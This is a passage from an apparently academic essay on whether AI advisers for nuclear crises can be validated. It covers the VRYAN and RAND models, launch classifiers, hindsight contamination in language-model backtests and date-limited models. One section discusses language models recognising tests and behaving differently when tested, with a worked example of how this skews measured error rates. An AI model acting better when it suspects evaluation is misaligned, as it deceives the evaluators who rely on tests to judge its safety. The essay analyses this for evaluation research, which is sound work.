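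Aircraft and buildings are a harder case for Parnas, because people sensibly rely on them without first testing them in the worst turbulence imaginable or a once-in-a-century wind. Engineers can justify this because the physics of wings and walls lets them reason from moderate loads to severe ones. The same defence would apply to a nuclear adviser only if its task had similar physics behind it.

### Warning computers and the rising moon

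Missile-defence software would have directed weapons with almost no time for people to intervene, so it is a poor comparison for an AI adviser. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) extended the worry to warning and command computers, where officers can intervene before weapons are used.

On 3 June 1980, a failed chip caused a false alert in the American warning network. The network constantly sent filler messages to test its links. These had the same form as an attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip's failure replaced the zero with random digits. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers noticed that different command posts were seeing different attacks, and cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. Borning did not think that the United States had come near to launching anything. He worried about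 the same fault on a day when the officers already expected an attack, and when Soviet forces might respond to the American alert with their own. Testing the two countries' systems under those conditions would require both to go on high alert together many times, which would itself be unacceptably dangerous.

An older false alert shows why ordinary use is no substitute for testing in a real crisis. On 5 October 1960, the warning system at NORAD indicated with 99.9 per cent certainty that the United States was under massive missile attack. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when writing the system's specification, so a mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have helped. Routine operation exposes a mistake like this quickly because the moon rises every day, but a mistake about something that happens only in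 a crisis could stay in the program for decades. Carter (1985) raised the same possibility about nuclear command as a whole, where even good equipment and well-trained users might leave "an ineradicable residue of uncertainty".

None of these programs learned from data or produced open-ended text, so the history supports the fifth premise up to a point. But engineers don't distrust every technology equally. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* would bar AI from nuclear command systems because nobody can assure it, and would also keep ordinary software to a minimum wherever hardware is easier to assure. This ranking makes sense because testers can try every state of a small circuit, but not every state of a large program. Simplicity mostly makes a machine easier to verify, though, and a simpler one would have raised the same alarm if its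 designers had also forgotten the moon.

### VRYAN

In these American systems, computers processed signals from sensors. The KGB used a computer program to estimate when the United States might be tempted to attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review in which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 to be genuine, describes the program in detail.

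The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It contained 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated the data, and the state planning committee contributed classified figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

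The program calculated a single score for Soviet power from all this, on a scale that fixed American power at 100. Its experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to allow a margin. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage of the review, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but the board did not present this as established policy. The Politburo reportedly received VRYAN's results once a month, and the board could not tell how much they influenced it. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency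 plans based on the scores. But it suspected that a number from a computer would appeal to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

Other accounts describe the project differently. A CIA study (1997) presents RYAN as a programme for collecting intelligence on American war preparations, which accompanied a Soviet intelligence alert in 1981. Miles places the project at the research stage in 1983. These accounts may describe different parts of one effort, which included both a model that scored the balance of power and a list of warning signs for agents to watch. Some version of the model was probably running by 1981, because that year the KGB used a computer program several years old to prepare a forecast, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. But if Miles is right, the board may oversimplify when it describes a finished model sending regular reports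 to the Politburo.

Nobody could have shown that the scores were right. Auditors could have checked that the staff had entered the correct figures and that the computer had combined them as intended, but they could not have checked whether the weights were right. Suppose an invented version has only three inputs, and the Soviet Union scores 80 for military power, 40 for its economy and 30 for political influence. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a total of 62, which is on the safe side of the 60 line, while weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give 45 from the same data. No measurement of "total power" exists that could settle which weights are better.

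No past cases supported the threshold either. The United States did not attack when the score was 45, which is consistent with a real danger point of 40, of 20, or with none at all. Soviet power must have fallen much further by 1991, when the country broke up, and the United States still did not attack. This counts against the KGB's assumption that decisive superiority would tempt Washington to strike, but it is only one case, and it came too late to help anyone reading the scores in 1984.

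The advisory board had some evidence on a narrower question, which was how many warheads Soviet forces could deliver after a surprise attack. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that they could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 needed for their wartime objectives. This helps explain a low score for Soviet security, but Soviet weakness was not evidence that the United States intended to attack. VRYAN was a rule-based system with explicit weights chosen by people, yet its central output was as hard to validate as anything a language model produces today.

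### RAND's Ivans and Sams

The Pentagon was meanwhile paying RAND for a rule-based program that also dealt with the decisions of national leaders. Officials wanted to learn from wargames, but a single game was slow and expensive and gave little idea of what would have happened with a different president or Soviet leader. *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) describes how RAND replaced the players with programs called agents. A Red Agent played the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent played the United States, a Scenario Agent made decisions for other countries, and a Force Agent worked out the results of battles. Together they became known as the RAND Strategy Assessment System.

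The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in 1981, described each situation with fifteen numbers for such things as the location and level of the conflict. For a fairly small number of situations, its builders had written down what Moscow would do. When a new situation x came up, the agent looked for the stored situation y at the smallest distance, which we can write as

d = √[w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … + w₁₅(x₁₅ − y₁₅)²]

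and took the action stored there. The weights w determine, for example, whether a change of location counts for more than a rise in the level of fighting. The builders chose this scaling subjectively, so different builders could have produced a different Soviet Union from the same stored cases. Davis called this agent "essentially a black box", although it had not learned anything from data.

Later agents followed written rules. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how an analyst would build one. The analyst would first write a short essay on the leadership's world view, values and temperament, then fill in a checklist on matters such as its willingness to use nuclear weapons, and eventually write many if-then rules. Under one sample rule, the agent treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional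 war in Europe. RAND called its models of Soviet leaders "Ivans" and its models of American leaders "Sams", and planned alternative versions of each because it was so uncertain how either country would behave.

The builders of an expert system normally take its rules from people who are good at the task, and then compare the program with those people. Davis and colleagues had no such people to consult. There had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars, so nobody had rules that experience had shown to be right. Instead they held seminar games in which small groups, including some people with long experience of wargaming or policymaking, talked through the decisions in a crisis. They became convinced that their prototypes captured most of the issues these participants thought important, and described this conclusion as "inherently and unabashedly subjective". The main test of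 the rules was therefore their agreement with informed opinion, and human benchmarks for language models have the same weakness.

RAND handled this weakness better than the KGB did. An analyst could try a strategy against several Ivans and see which would defeat it, without knowing which was most like the real Soviet leadership. If the KGB had run VRYAN with several sets of weights, the Politburo might have seen a range such as 45 to 62 and been less impressed by any one figure. Davis still favoured this use of AI decades later. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want AI to help players understand the possible perspectives of adversaries who may themselves be uncertain or mistaken.

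But RAND also proposed using the models as decision aids, which would assess the situation and help human players organise their discussion of the options. In a game, a decision aid that leaves out an important option does little harm. In a real crisis, the same aid would be an AI adviser, and the seminar games would be weak evidence for relying on it.

### What a missile test can show

A classifier that detects missile launches is the best counterexample to the fifth premise. States test missiles, and rockets carry satellites into space several times a week. According to Borning, satellites detect the infrared glow of the burning engine within seconds, and American radars can detect a long-range missile from Russia about halfway through its flight. The correct answer doesn't depend on the classifier, because the rocket's owner knows when it took off, and others can usually confirm where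 it went.

Launch detection provides many more test cases than crises do. If sensors observed five suitable launches a week, they would collect 300 in little more than a year. If a classifier recognised all 300, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for a similar mix of launches. Quiet days, such as those in the NORAD record, can be used to test for false alarms.

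Launches test both main parts of the job: recognising a plume, the stream of hot gas behind the engine, against a changing background, and working out a trajectory. A space rocket and a long-range missile can look alike at first, but the rocket puts something into orbit and the missile comes down again, so evaluators can check whether the system tells them apart and how soon. They can also compare the predicted landing point with the real one. The laws of motion are the same in war as in peace, so launch detection has some of the same grounds for trust as aircraft and buildings.

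That protection has limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists shortcomings in training data, a poor match between tool and task, and adversary action among the technical problems that could raise nuclear risk. All three could affect a launch classifier. Its training data may not include the enemy's newest missile, and it may have learned to recognise launches from familiar test sites but not from a submarine in an unexpected place.

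A mass attack would also differ from a series of single tests, and in one respect it should be easier to notice. If the classifier misses 1 per cent of launches and the misses are independent, it would miss about two missiles out of 200, and the alarm would still sound. The danger is a fault that affects all the missiles together. For instance, hundreds of simultaneous tracks might overload the computers and give leaders a late or badly wrong count. Parnas complained that the designers of missile-defence software could not predict the worst load it would face.

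Decoys matter less to a program that only looks for burning engines than to one that counts warheads, since a missile normally releases its decoys later in flight. A state can test a warhead-counting program against its own decoys but can only guess at an enemy's. Jamming is a more serious problem for both programs. Unlike a company launching a communications satellite, an attacker has strong reasons to blind the satellites, jam the radars or imitate harmless signals.

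Engineers can narrow some of these gaps in ways that VRYAN's builders could not. They can fire several missiles together, release their own decoys and jam their own sensors, and they will know the right answer each time because they arranged the test. There has never been a real attack, so they still cannot measure how the system would perform in one, but they can name the main differences between a test and an attack and study several of them one by one.

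The intent behind a launch is harder to determine. A missile on a training flight can have the same plume as one carrying a warhead to a city. The trajectory helps, because a missile heading for empty ocean is probably a test. But if a single missile is heading for a military base, even a perfect track does not show whether the launch is an accident, a warning or the first of many.

### Sorting systems by task

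Discussions of "early warning" often combine tasks that have very different test data. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to be used in three parts of nuclear command: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Their strategic warning category includes both detecting a missile launch and noticing unusual activity in an adversary's military posture. Evaluators can test launch detection on many known launches, but they have few cases in which they know what unusual activity meant.

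Borning retells a case, first described by the political scientist Paul Bracken, that shows how unrelated events can look like a single attack. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving towards the Mediterranean. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were part of an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Evaluators could test a modern program on each item separately, because examples of birds and aircraft are plentiful. To test whether it would wrongly combine such reports into one attack, they would need many cases in which similar reports arrived together during a crisis.

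The table separates four tasks that an adviser might perform.

| Task | Test cases with known answers | What the cases leave out | Kinds of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Missile tests, space launches and long periods with no launch | Mass launches, unfamiliar missiles, an enemy's jamming | Rule-based systems and classifiers; a generative system could report the result |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | Thousands of false alarms and harmless launches | Any real attack, and most crisis conditions | Rules for combining sensors, classifiers, or a generative system that summarises reports |
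| Inferring intent | A few past crises, often with disputed answers | What leaders had decided, if they had decided anything | Weighted models such as VRYAN, classifiers trained on analysts' labels, or language models |
| Recommending a response | Almost none, because leaders follow only one course | How the rejected options would have ended | Rule-based decision aids such as RAND's, or language models |

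The amount of test data falls from the top of the table to the bottom, and changing the kind of system does little to increase it. If developers gave a language model the sensor readings and asked it whether a missile had taken off, evaluators could score it on the same 300 launches as a classifier and find out whether it was less accurate or too slow. A classifier that predicted surprise attacks would be no easier to validate than VRYAN. Its developers would probably have to train it on situations that analysts had labelled as dangerous, and a high score would then show that it had learned the analysts' opinions.

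In practice, particular kinds of system tend to be used for particular tasks. Developers usually need labelled examples to train a classifier, so classifiers mostly appear where somebody already has the right answers. People can write rules about almost anything, and a language model will answer almost any question, including questions whose answers nobody can check. Classifiers therefore partly deserve their better reputation, but the reason is the jobs developers usually give them. Scharre drew a similar distinction between tasks in the CSIS debate when he contrasted finding missile launchers with predicting an attack.

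A product that does several of these tasks could mislead its buyers. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each function uses the results of others, and they expect AI to improve several of them at once. An adviser might detect launches, estimate the enemy's intent and draft a response on the same screen. Officers who had seen it identify 300 launches correctly could easily come to trust its estimate of intent too, even though those launches are no evidence that it can judge intent.

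The fifth premise is therefore false as a claim about whole categories of AI, because evaluators can test a launch classifier on much of its main job. It is more defensible as a claim about a single task. If nobody knows the right answers for a task, evaluators lack them for every kind of system that attempts it. On this version, the suspicion people direct at language models also applies to a rule-based program that infers intent. But the missing answers may not hinder the evaluation of both equally, since evaluators have other ways to examine a program, such as reading its rules, and these may work better on some systems than on others.

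## Whether generative systems are harder to validate

When nobody knows the right answers for a task, evaluators can still read a program's rules, run it on old crises and watch how it behaves in exercises. People who regard generative systems as a special case argue that these checks work less well on a language model, and that there is far more to check.

### Reading the rules

Messmer divides the AI that states might use in nuclear decisions into rule-based systems and neural networks, the trained models behind most modern classifiers and all large language models. A rule-based system applies the same rules each time, so its decisions are consistent and reproducible. A neural network picks out patterns in ways that people find hard to follow, and it may not reach the same decision twice. Messmer worries that such a model will make a wrong decision and its operators will lack the time or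 information to challenge it.

Reading a program's rules helps to verify it but does not show that the rules are right, as VRYAN's weights and NORAD's moon alarm illustrate. Similarly, a program that always gives the same answer is easier to study, but following it is no safer if that answer is wrong.

Messmer's division also makes it hard to single out generative systems, because it usually groups launch classifiers with chatbots. Yet nobody could test VRYAN even though it was readable, and a launch classifier may have a measured error rate even if its workings can't be read. Neural networks don't have to be erratic either. A classifier with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same input, and developers can make a language model's output mostly repeatable by removing chance from its choice of words.

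Still, being able to read a system's rules is most useful where testing is impossible. One of RAND's sample rules treated NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war. A specialist on the Soviet Union could dispute that rule, and its builders could change it, without waiting for a war to test it. Nobody can check the billions of weights in a language model by reading them. But the advantage shrinks as rule-based systems grow. A careful reader can follow fifty rules, but probably not VRYAN's 40,000 weighted items.

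Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, have a language model fill in a standard form of analysis, such as a table of options scored against weighted criteria, and then use ordinary arithmetic to choose the best option. They call the line between the model's hidden reasoning and this visible procedure the "Explainability Barrier". An auditor can check the arithmetic and see which criterion decided the result. But the scores still come from the model's hidden reasoning, and Jansen and Pehlke accept that their method cannot make the model transparent. Older systems share this weakness, since the weights in RAND's first Red Agent also came from somebody's unexplained judgement.

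### Models that know how Cuba ended

A backtest runs a system on past events and gives it only what people knew at the time. Backtests of language models have a flaw called hindsight contamination, because evaluators can control what goes into the prompt but not what the model learned in training, which includes many accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended.

Jansen and Pehlke replayed the crisis as a game. Language models played the two sides and moved in turn, proposing one to three actions at each step, which produced a tree of possible games up to four moves deep. Another model scored every ending for both sides. An ordinary algorithm then worked backwards from the endings to find the path the game would follow if each side always chose the move that served it best. Jansen and Pehlke ran the procedure 60 times.

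Jansen and Pehlke compared the results with a four-step outline based on a game theorist's account of 1962: an American blockade with a public warning, Soviet defiance in public with a private willingness to negotiate, an exchange of assurances, and a Soviet withdrawal. GPT-5 labelled each step as escalating, signalling, de-escalating or waiting. It also labelled each path as a whole, classing 56 of the 60 (93 per cent) as de-escalation. Jansen and Pehlke conclude that the game reliably reproduces how the crisis ended.

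This is weak evidence that the models reasoned well about the crisis. A program that always chose de-escalation would have scored 60 out of 60. The test included no crisis that ended in war, such as that of July 1914, so it could not show whether the method distinguishes such crises from those that end in peace.

The intermediate steps matched the historical record much less often than the endings did. In the 43 paths with four steps, the first move matched the historical label 53 per cent of the time, the second 44 per cent and the third 35 per cent. Random guessing among four labels would match 25 per cent of the time. If the matches were independent, only three or four of the 43 paths would have followed the historical sequence throughout.

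Jansen and Pehlke report no check for contamination. The mismatched middle steps do not rule it out, because a model can learn that the crisis ended peacefully without learning the order of events, and the peaceful ending produced the 93 per cent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, where the states were fictional versions of the same two powers, some games reached strategic nuclear war within four or five turns. The rules and models differed, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of knowing the ending. Researchers could easily test for that effect by replaying Cuba with the names, places and weapons changed, although a model might recognise the story anyway.

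### Telling a model to forget

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, but this worked only partly in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. Some questions were about events that happened before any model's training data ended, and the rest were about events that happened after all the training data ended. Every model was told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets of questions. Instead, it closed only 48 per cent of the gap in performance, and only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is the hardest to suppress, which would make Cuba a particularly bad case.

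Models trained to reason at length kept to the cutoff date in 98.8 per cent of their written explanations, yet they had a larger gap than the other models. An auditor reading those explanations would have found almost nothing wrong. This counts against using a model's stated reasons as a substitute for readable rules, because those reasons may omit knowledge that shaped the answer.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a backtest question can reveal its own answer, even if the model has no memory of what happened. Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator asks a model to answer, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can already mark the question only if the answer is no, and the model can infer this. The problem is especially stark for nuclear crises. A model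 asked today about a crisis in 1962 can infer that it did not end in all-out nuclear war, because people are still around to run the evaluation. The model can do this without knowing anything about the Cuban crisis, as long as it can tell that the crisis is an old one.

Letting an AI adviser search for information can also leak later knowledge into the test. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected interest in Wuhan that came from the pandemic. An adviser searching an archive "as of October 1962" might similarly find reports on Soviet submarines near the top, because historians have since established how much the submarines mattered, and so get help that Kennedy's advisers didn't have.

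### What half a memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how much contamination inflates a score. They use the Brier score, which squares the distance between a forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Let b be the score that a model would get honestly, and let w be the share of the distance between its honest forecast and the true outcome that leaked knowledge removes. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the contaminated score is (1 − w)²b, and the unearned improvement is

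b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w)

Kennedy's higher estimate of the risk of war in 1962 was 50 per cent. A forecast at that level, made without knowledge of the outcome, would have a Brier score of 0.25, since the war did not happen. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 25 per cent, the score falls to about 0.06. Because a perfect forecast scores 0, this shift gives three-quarters of the improvement that fully knowing the outcome would give.

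Because the formula multiplies b by a function of w, leakage does the most damage when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training text covered it thoroughly. The Cuban missile crisis meets both conditions. Evaluators could choose obscure crises instead, but these tend to have thinner records, which makes the right answers harder to establish.

Evaluators also cannot tell from the scores alone how much they are inflated. The usual check compares a model's performance on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only events that happened after the training data ended, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still failed. Training data contains more information about the months just before the cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as memorised outcomes. Some of the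 gap in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* may therefore come from background knowledge of the period instead of remembered outcomes. The distinction hardly matters for a replay of 1962, because Kennedy's advisers had neither.

Zhang and Stadie do not think that contamination ruins every backtest. After they adjusted for the legitimate advantage, five models with suspicious gaps showed no significant leakage, though their tests could have missed small amounts. They found one clear sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5 around its December 2025 cutoff. They needed either many questions on both sides of a known cutoff or a comparable model that had not seen the outcomes to make these adjustments. There have been too few nuclear crises for the first method, and for the Cuban missile crisis the second would require a comparable model trained only on text from before October 1962.

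People who write rules also have hindsight. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget that the Second World War followed. Similarly, somebody who writes a rule today that favours a private concession may have taken it from the Cuban missile crisis, and testing the program on that crisis would then be circular.

Evaluators can do more about a system's prior knowledge of a historical test crisis when the system is not a language model. RAND's first Red Agent received each situation as fifteen numbers, so it could have recognised the Cuban missile crisis only if its builders had stored that crisis among its cases, which anybody could have checked. If a classifier's training data include a crisis, its developers can delete it and retrain the classifier. A language model's knowledge of the Cuban missile crisis is spread through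 its weights, and Göttlich and colleagues hold that no prompt can fully remove it.

### Models that stop in 1913, 1930 or 1946

The remaining remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared this with methods that require less computing. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and its prose resembled twenty-first-century writing even after they gave it twenty examples. Further training on period text produced a better imitation, which fooled an automated judge. But experts who saw several answers side by side and had to pick the authentic one chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time and the imitation 30 per cent. Underwood and colleagues concluded that only training from scratch on old text guarantees that a model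 avoids anachronism, but their own small model of this kind wrote much less coherently than GPT-4o.

Several larger models now exist. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and training data cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and training data that stops at the end of 1930.

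Even these models contain traces of later events. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM contained information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, because library catalogues sometimes date every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, removed post-1918 material from a collection of Polish text before training models on it, but afterwards found 90 documents that had been missed, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Talkie contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leaks are small, but Talkie's would spoil a test on the Berlin blockade of 1948.

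A blind test on a later nuclear crisis would need a model whose training text ends before the crisis but late enough to cover the weapons and states involved. The training text for TypewriterLM and Talkie ends before physicists discovered nuclear fission. The text for the latest version of Ranke-4B could cover Hiroshima, but not the Soviet bomb of 1949 or intercontinental missiles. Evaluators could explain the missing developments in a briefing, but they would have to write it from documents of the time, without using hindsight to choose what to include. The test would also need several crises, with different outcomes and answers that historians do not dispute.

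Some models have more convenient cutoffs. Luo and colleagues mention a family with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, including the eve of the Cuban crisis, but these models are tiny and analyse text instead of writing it. Other models have cutoffs for every year from 2000 to 2024. The earliest of these could be tested blind on the 2001–2002 standoff between India and Pakistan, but even the largest has only four billion parameters, so they may not be able to follow the briefing.

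There appears to be no published test of a date-limited model on a later nuclear crisis. Luo and colleagues name retrospective forecasting as a possible future use. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of later events are to Talkie, and found that the surprise rises after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s. This shows how unexpected the Cold War was from the standpoint of 1930, but not whether the model could give advice during a Cold War crisis.

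Even a successful test would validate only the date-limited model, and evaluators would learn little about the advisers that governments might buy. When Luo and colleagues asked about events from before each model's cutoff, TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for about 6 per cent of them, and Talkie for about 35 per cent. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie in a psychology experiment and kept the conversations structured, partly because it is less able to stay coherent over long exchanges. They add that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff. If Talkie gave poor advice on the Berlin blockade, evaluators could not tell whether the cause was its ignorance of the future, its size or the errors in its scanned books.

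### A test that expires

Evaluators can also wait for a new crisis and question current models before anyone trains them on the outcome. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the war that began in the Middle East in February 2026. They picked eleven moments from the war's first days, gave five models the news published before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The models answered each question with a probability.

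The researchers scored the models by how close these probabilities came to what happened, on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.5. The models averaged 0.79 on energy and economic shocks, but 0.67 on both the crossing of military thresholds and political signalling. Once nine countries were involved, the researchers asked whether the war would widen further, and the models averaged only 0.55 on those questions. The models were weakest on some of the subjects closest to a nuclear adviser's job.

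This is the nearest thing to a blind test of current models on a real crisis, and it avoids most of the problems with Cuba. But all 42 questions are about one war, so by the earlier formula for correlated questions, they provide about as much evidence as three independent ones if the correlation is 0.3. Only one question was about whether nuclear weapons could be used, and a program that always answered no would have got it right. The test covered predictions, so it could not show whether a recommendation would have been good.

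The test also loses value once developers train new models on accounts of the war, because evaluators can no longer test those models blind. They could still give the same test in ten years to a rule-based program if its authors finished it before the war. Evaluators of language models have to test on each crisis as it happens, using whatever models exist that month, and nuclear crises are so rare that developers will replace most versions before one occurs.

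### Behaving differently in a test

A model may also act differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. Researchers have found that recent language models can distinguish test prompts from ordinary use at rates well above chance, and developers have recorded statements in models' written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. The effect on the models' answers varies between models and tasks, and is harder to measure than their ability to recognize a test.

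Safety test results could be distorted even if an adviser recognises only some of the tests. An adviser might, for example, give seriously wrong advice in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real and in 2 per cent of those it treats as tests. If it recognised four out of five tests, evaluators would measure an error rate of 3.6 per cent. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 10 per cent rate in cases the adviser treats as real.

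Human players also know that they are in a game. This was true of the players at RAND and the people who played SIGNAL online, and officers usually know when they are in an exercise. If this knowledge disqualified a test, governments would have to discard most of what they have learned from wargames and much of their evidence about how crews perform.

The comparison is fair, though the software is easier to test in one way. Trying to convince a missile crew that an attack is real might set off a real alert, but an evaluator can run a copy of an AI adviser on an isolated computer and make the inputs as convincing as possible without frightening anyone. To make the simulation indistinguishable from a real nuclear crisis, however, the evaluator would have to know what the inputs look like in a real one, and there are too few real cases to learn that from.

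Because real crises are rare, an adviser may also make the opposite mistake and treat a real crisis as a test. Suppose developers run 10,000 simulated crises for every real one, and the details of the real crisis are 100 times more likely to appear in a real crisis than in a simulated one. Anyone reasoning from those frequencies would still put the chance that the crisis is real at about 1 per cent. A model has only its inputs to go on, whereas an officer on duty has other evidence, such as colleagues running down a corridor.

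Older software can also detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with code that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. But engineers had to write that code deliberately, and investigators could eventually find it. A launch classifier could also depend on cues that appear only in tests, for example if it had learned to recognise familiar launch sites. In a language model, the cue could be almost anything, such as a tidy plot or an invented country, and the model's behaviour can change in response without anyone intending it. Evaluators therefore have to show that a language model's behaviour in tests carries over to real use, which they can more often assume with simpler programs.

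A dangerous recommendation counts against an adviser whether or not it recognised the test. Test recognition weakens only the evidence from good behaviour, from which evaluators already had trouble drawing conclusions.

### More to test, and more often

A launch classifier has a short list of possible outputs, but a language model can produce an intelligence summary, a list of options, a draft message to an adversary or an answer to a question that its developers never considered. By the rule of three, evaluators need about 300 cases without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 per cent. If they want that assurance for each of forty kinds of request, they need 12,000 cases. If the developer replaces the model every three months and they start again each time, they need 48,000 cases a year.

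Validation may well have to start again when the model changes. In another experiment, Jansen and Pehlke had seven models apply the same scoring procedure to 102 investment proposals from an online organisation whose members vote on how to spend its money. One model approved 97 and another approved 27. Even two models from the same family differed, with GPT-5-mini approving 40 and GPT-5 approving 27. The visible procedure stayed the same, so an official who had approved it would have learned little about what a new model would do with it.

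Frequent changes are a problem for ordinary software too, as Parnas found with military aircraft. Governments can also restrict a language model by buying one version and keeping it for years, allowing it to answer only certain questions, and making it choose from a fixed list of options. Each restriction removes some of the reason for using a language model, but a government that decides against the restrictions is choosing a system that needs more testing.

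The breadth of language models also helps evaluators. They could have tested VRYAN only on the balance of power between two countries, but they can try a language model on hurricanes, bank failures, hostage negotiations and conventional wars, where outcomes are more plentiful, and look for faults that appear in all of them. A model that misreads contradictory reports about a flood will probably misread them in a nuclear crisis. Success carries over less easily. In the Middle East war, models performed well on energy markets but less well on escalation, although they were reading the same news about the same events. Tests in other fields can therefore rule out some language models that would otherwise look acceptable, but evaluators can't screen a program that only infers Soviet intentions in a comparable way.

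### What is left of the fifth premise

The fifth premise, that the lack of test cases affects every kind of AI equally, is false for whole categories of AI, as the example of launch classifiers showed. It is partly true for tasks such as inferring intent or recommending a response. No kind of system has cases with known answers for these tasks, so testing alone cannot validate any system that performs them. But the checks that evaluators use instead work better for some kinds of system than for others.

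Generative systems differ from other software mostly in degree. A short set of rules is easier to inspect than a long one, and both are easier to inspect than a neural network, whether or not it generates text. Scope depends largely on what a government allows a system to do. The difference in test recognition is large, but it is still one of degree. Other software can also respond to cues that appear only in tests, but language models can do so in many more ways and without anyone planning it.

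Hindsight contamination comes closest to a difference in kind between generative systems and others. Evaluators can keep knowledge of the Cuban missile crisis out of a test of a rule-based program by coding its inputs, and out of a test of a classifier by retraining it without that case. They have no way to do this with a current language model, and models trained without information about the crisis are too different to serve as substitutes.

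Contamination rules out a clean backtest of language models, which could have exposed very bad advisers. But even a perfect record on the known crises, without hindsight, would not have shown that an adviser was good, because its failure rate could still be high. A government choosing between a rule-based program and a language model to infer an enemy's intent would have somewhat more evidence about the rule-based program, but not enough to validate either.

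The gap gives some reason to single out generative systems, because it forces evaluators to rely on substitutes, and some of these work worse on language models. The argument therefore goes too far in concluding that the gap gives no such reason. But it is right on the larger point that anyone who rejects a language model for this job because nobody can validate it should reject a modern VRYAN for the same reason.

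Governments may have other reasons for special rules on generative systems, none of which depend on the shortage of crises. Shanahan, for example, complains that language models are brittle and skewed. Fluent prose may persuade a tired official more easily than a number on a scale, and an adversary could plant false documents where a model will read them. Analysts also already use language models, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. A rule requiring them to label any report a model had helped write would have been useful in that case, even if there had been many nuclear crises to test the model on.

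## What could justify relying on an adviser with no track record

Presidents already rely on advisers whom nobody has validated for nuclear war. No serving general, diplomat or national security adviser has guided a president through one. If presidents should rely only on validated advisers in a nuclear crisis, as the first premise holds, they should not rely on these people either. Refusing all advice would not help, because a president's own judgement is equally untested.

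The premise is therefore too broad as it stands. Its defenders can fix it by arguing that people, unlike software, offer something in place of a track record, or by requiring less evidence when an adviser has less influence.

### Why leaders trust people

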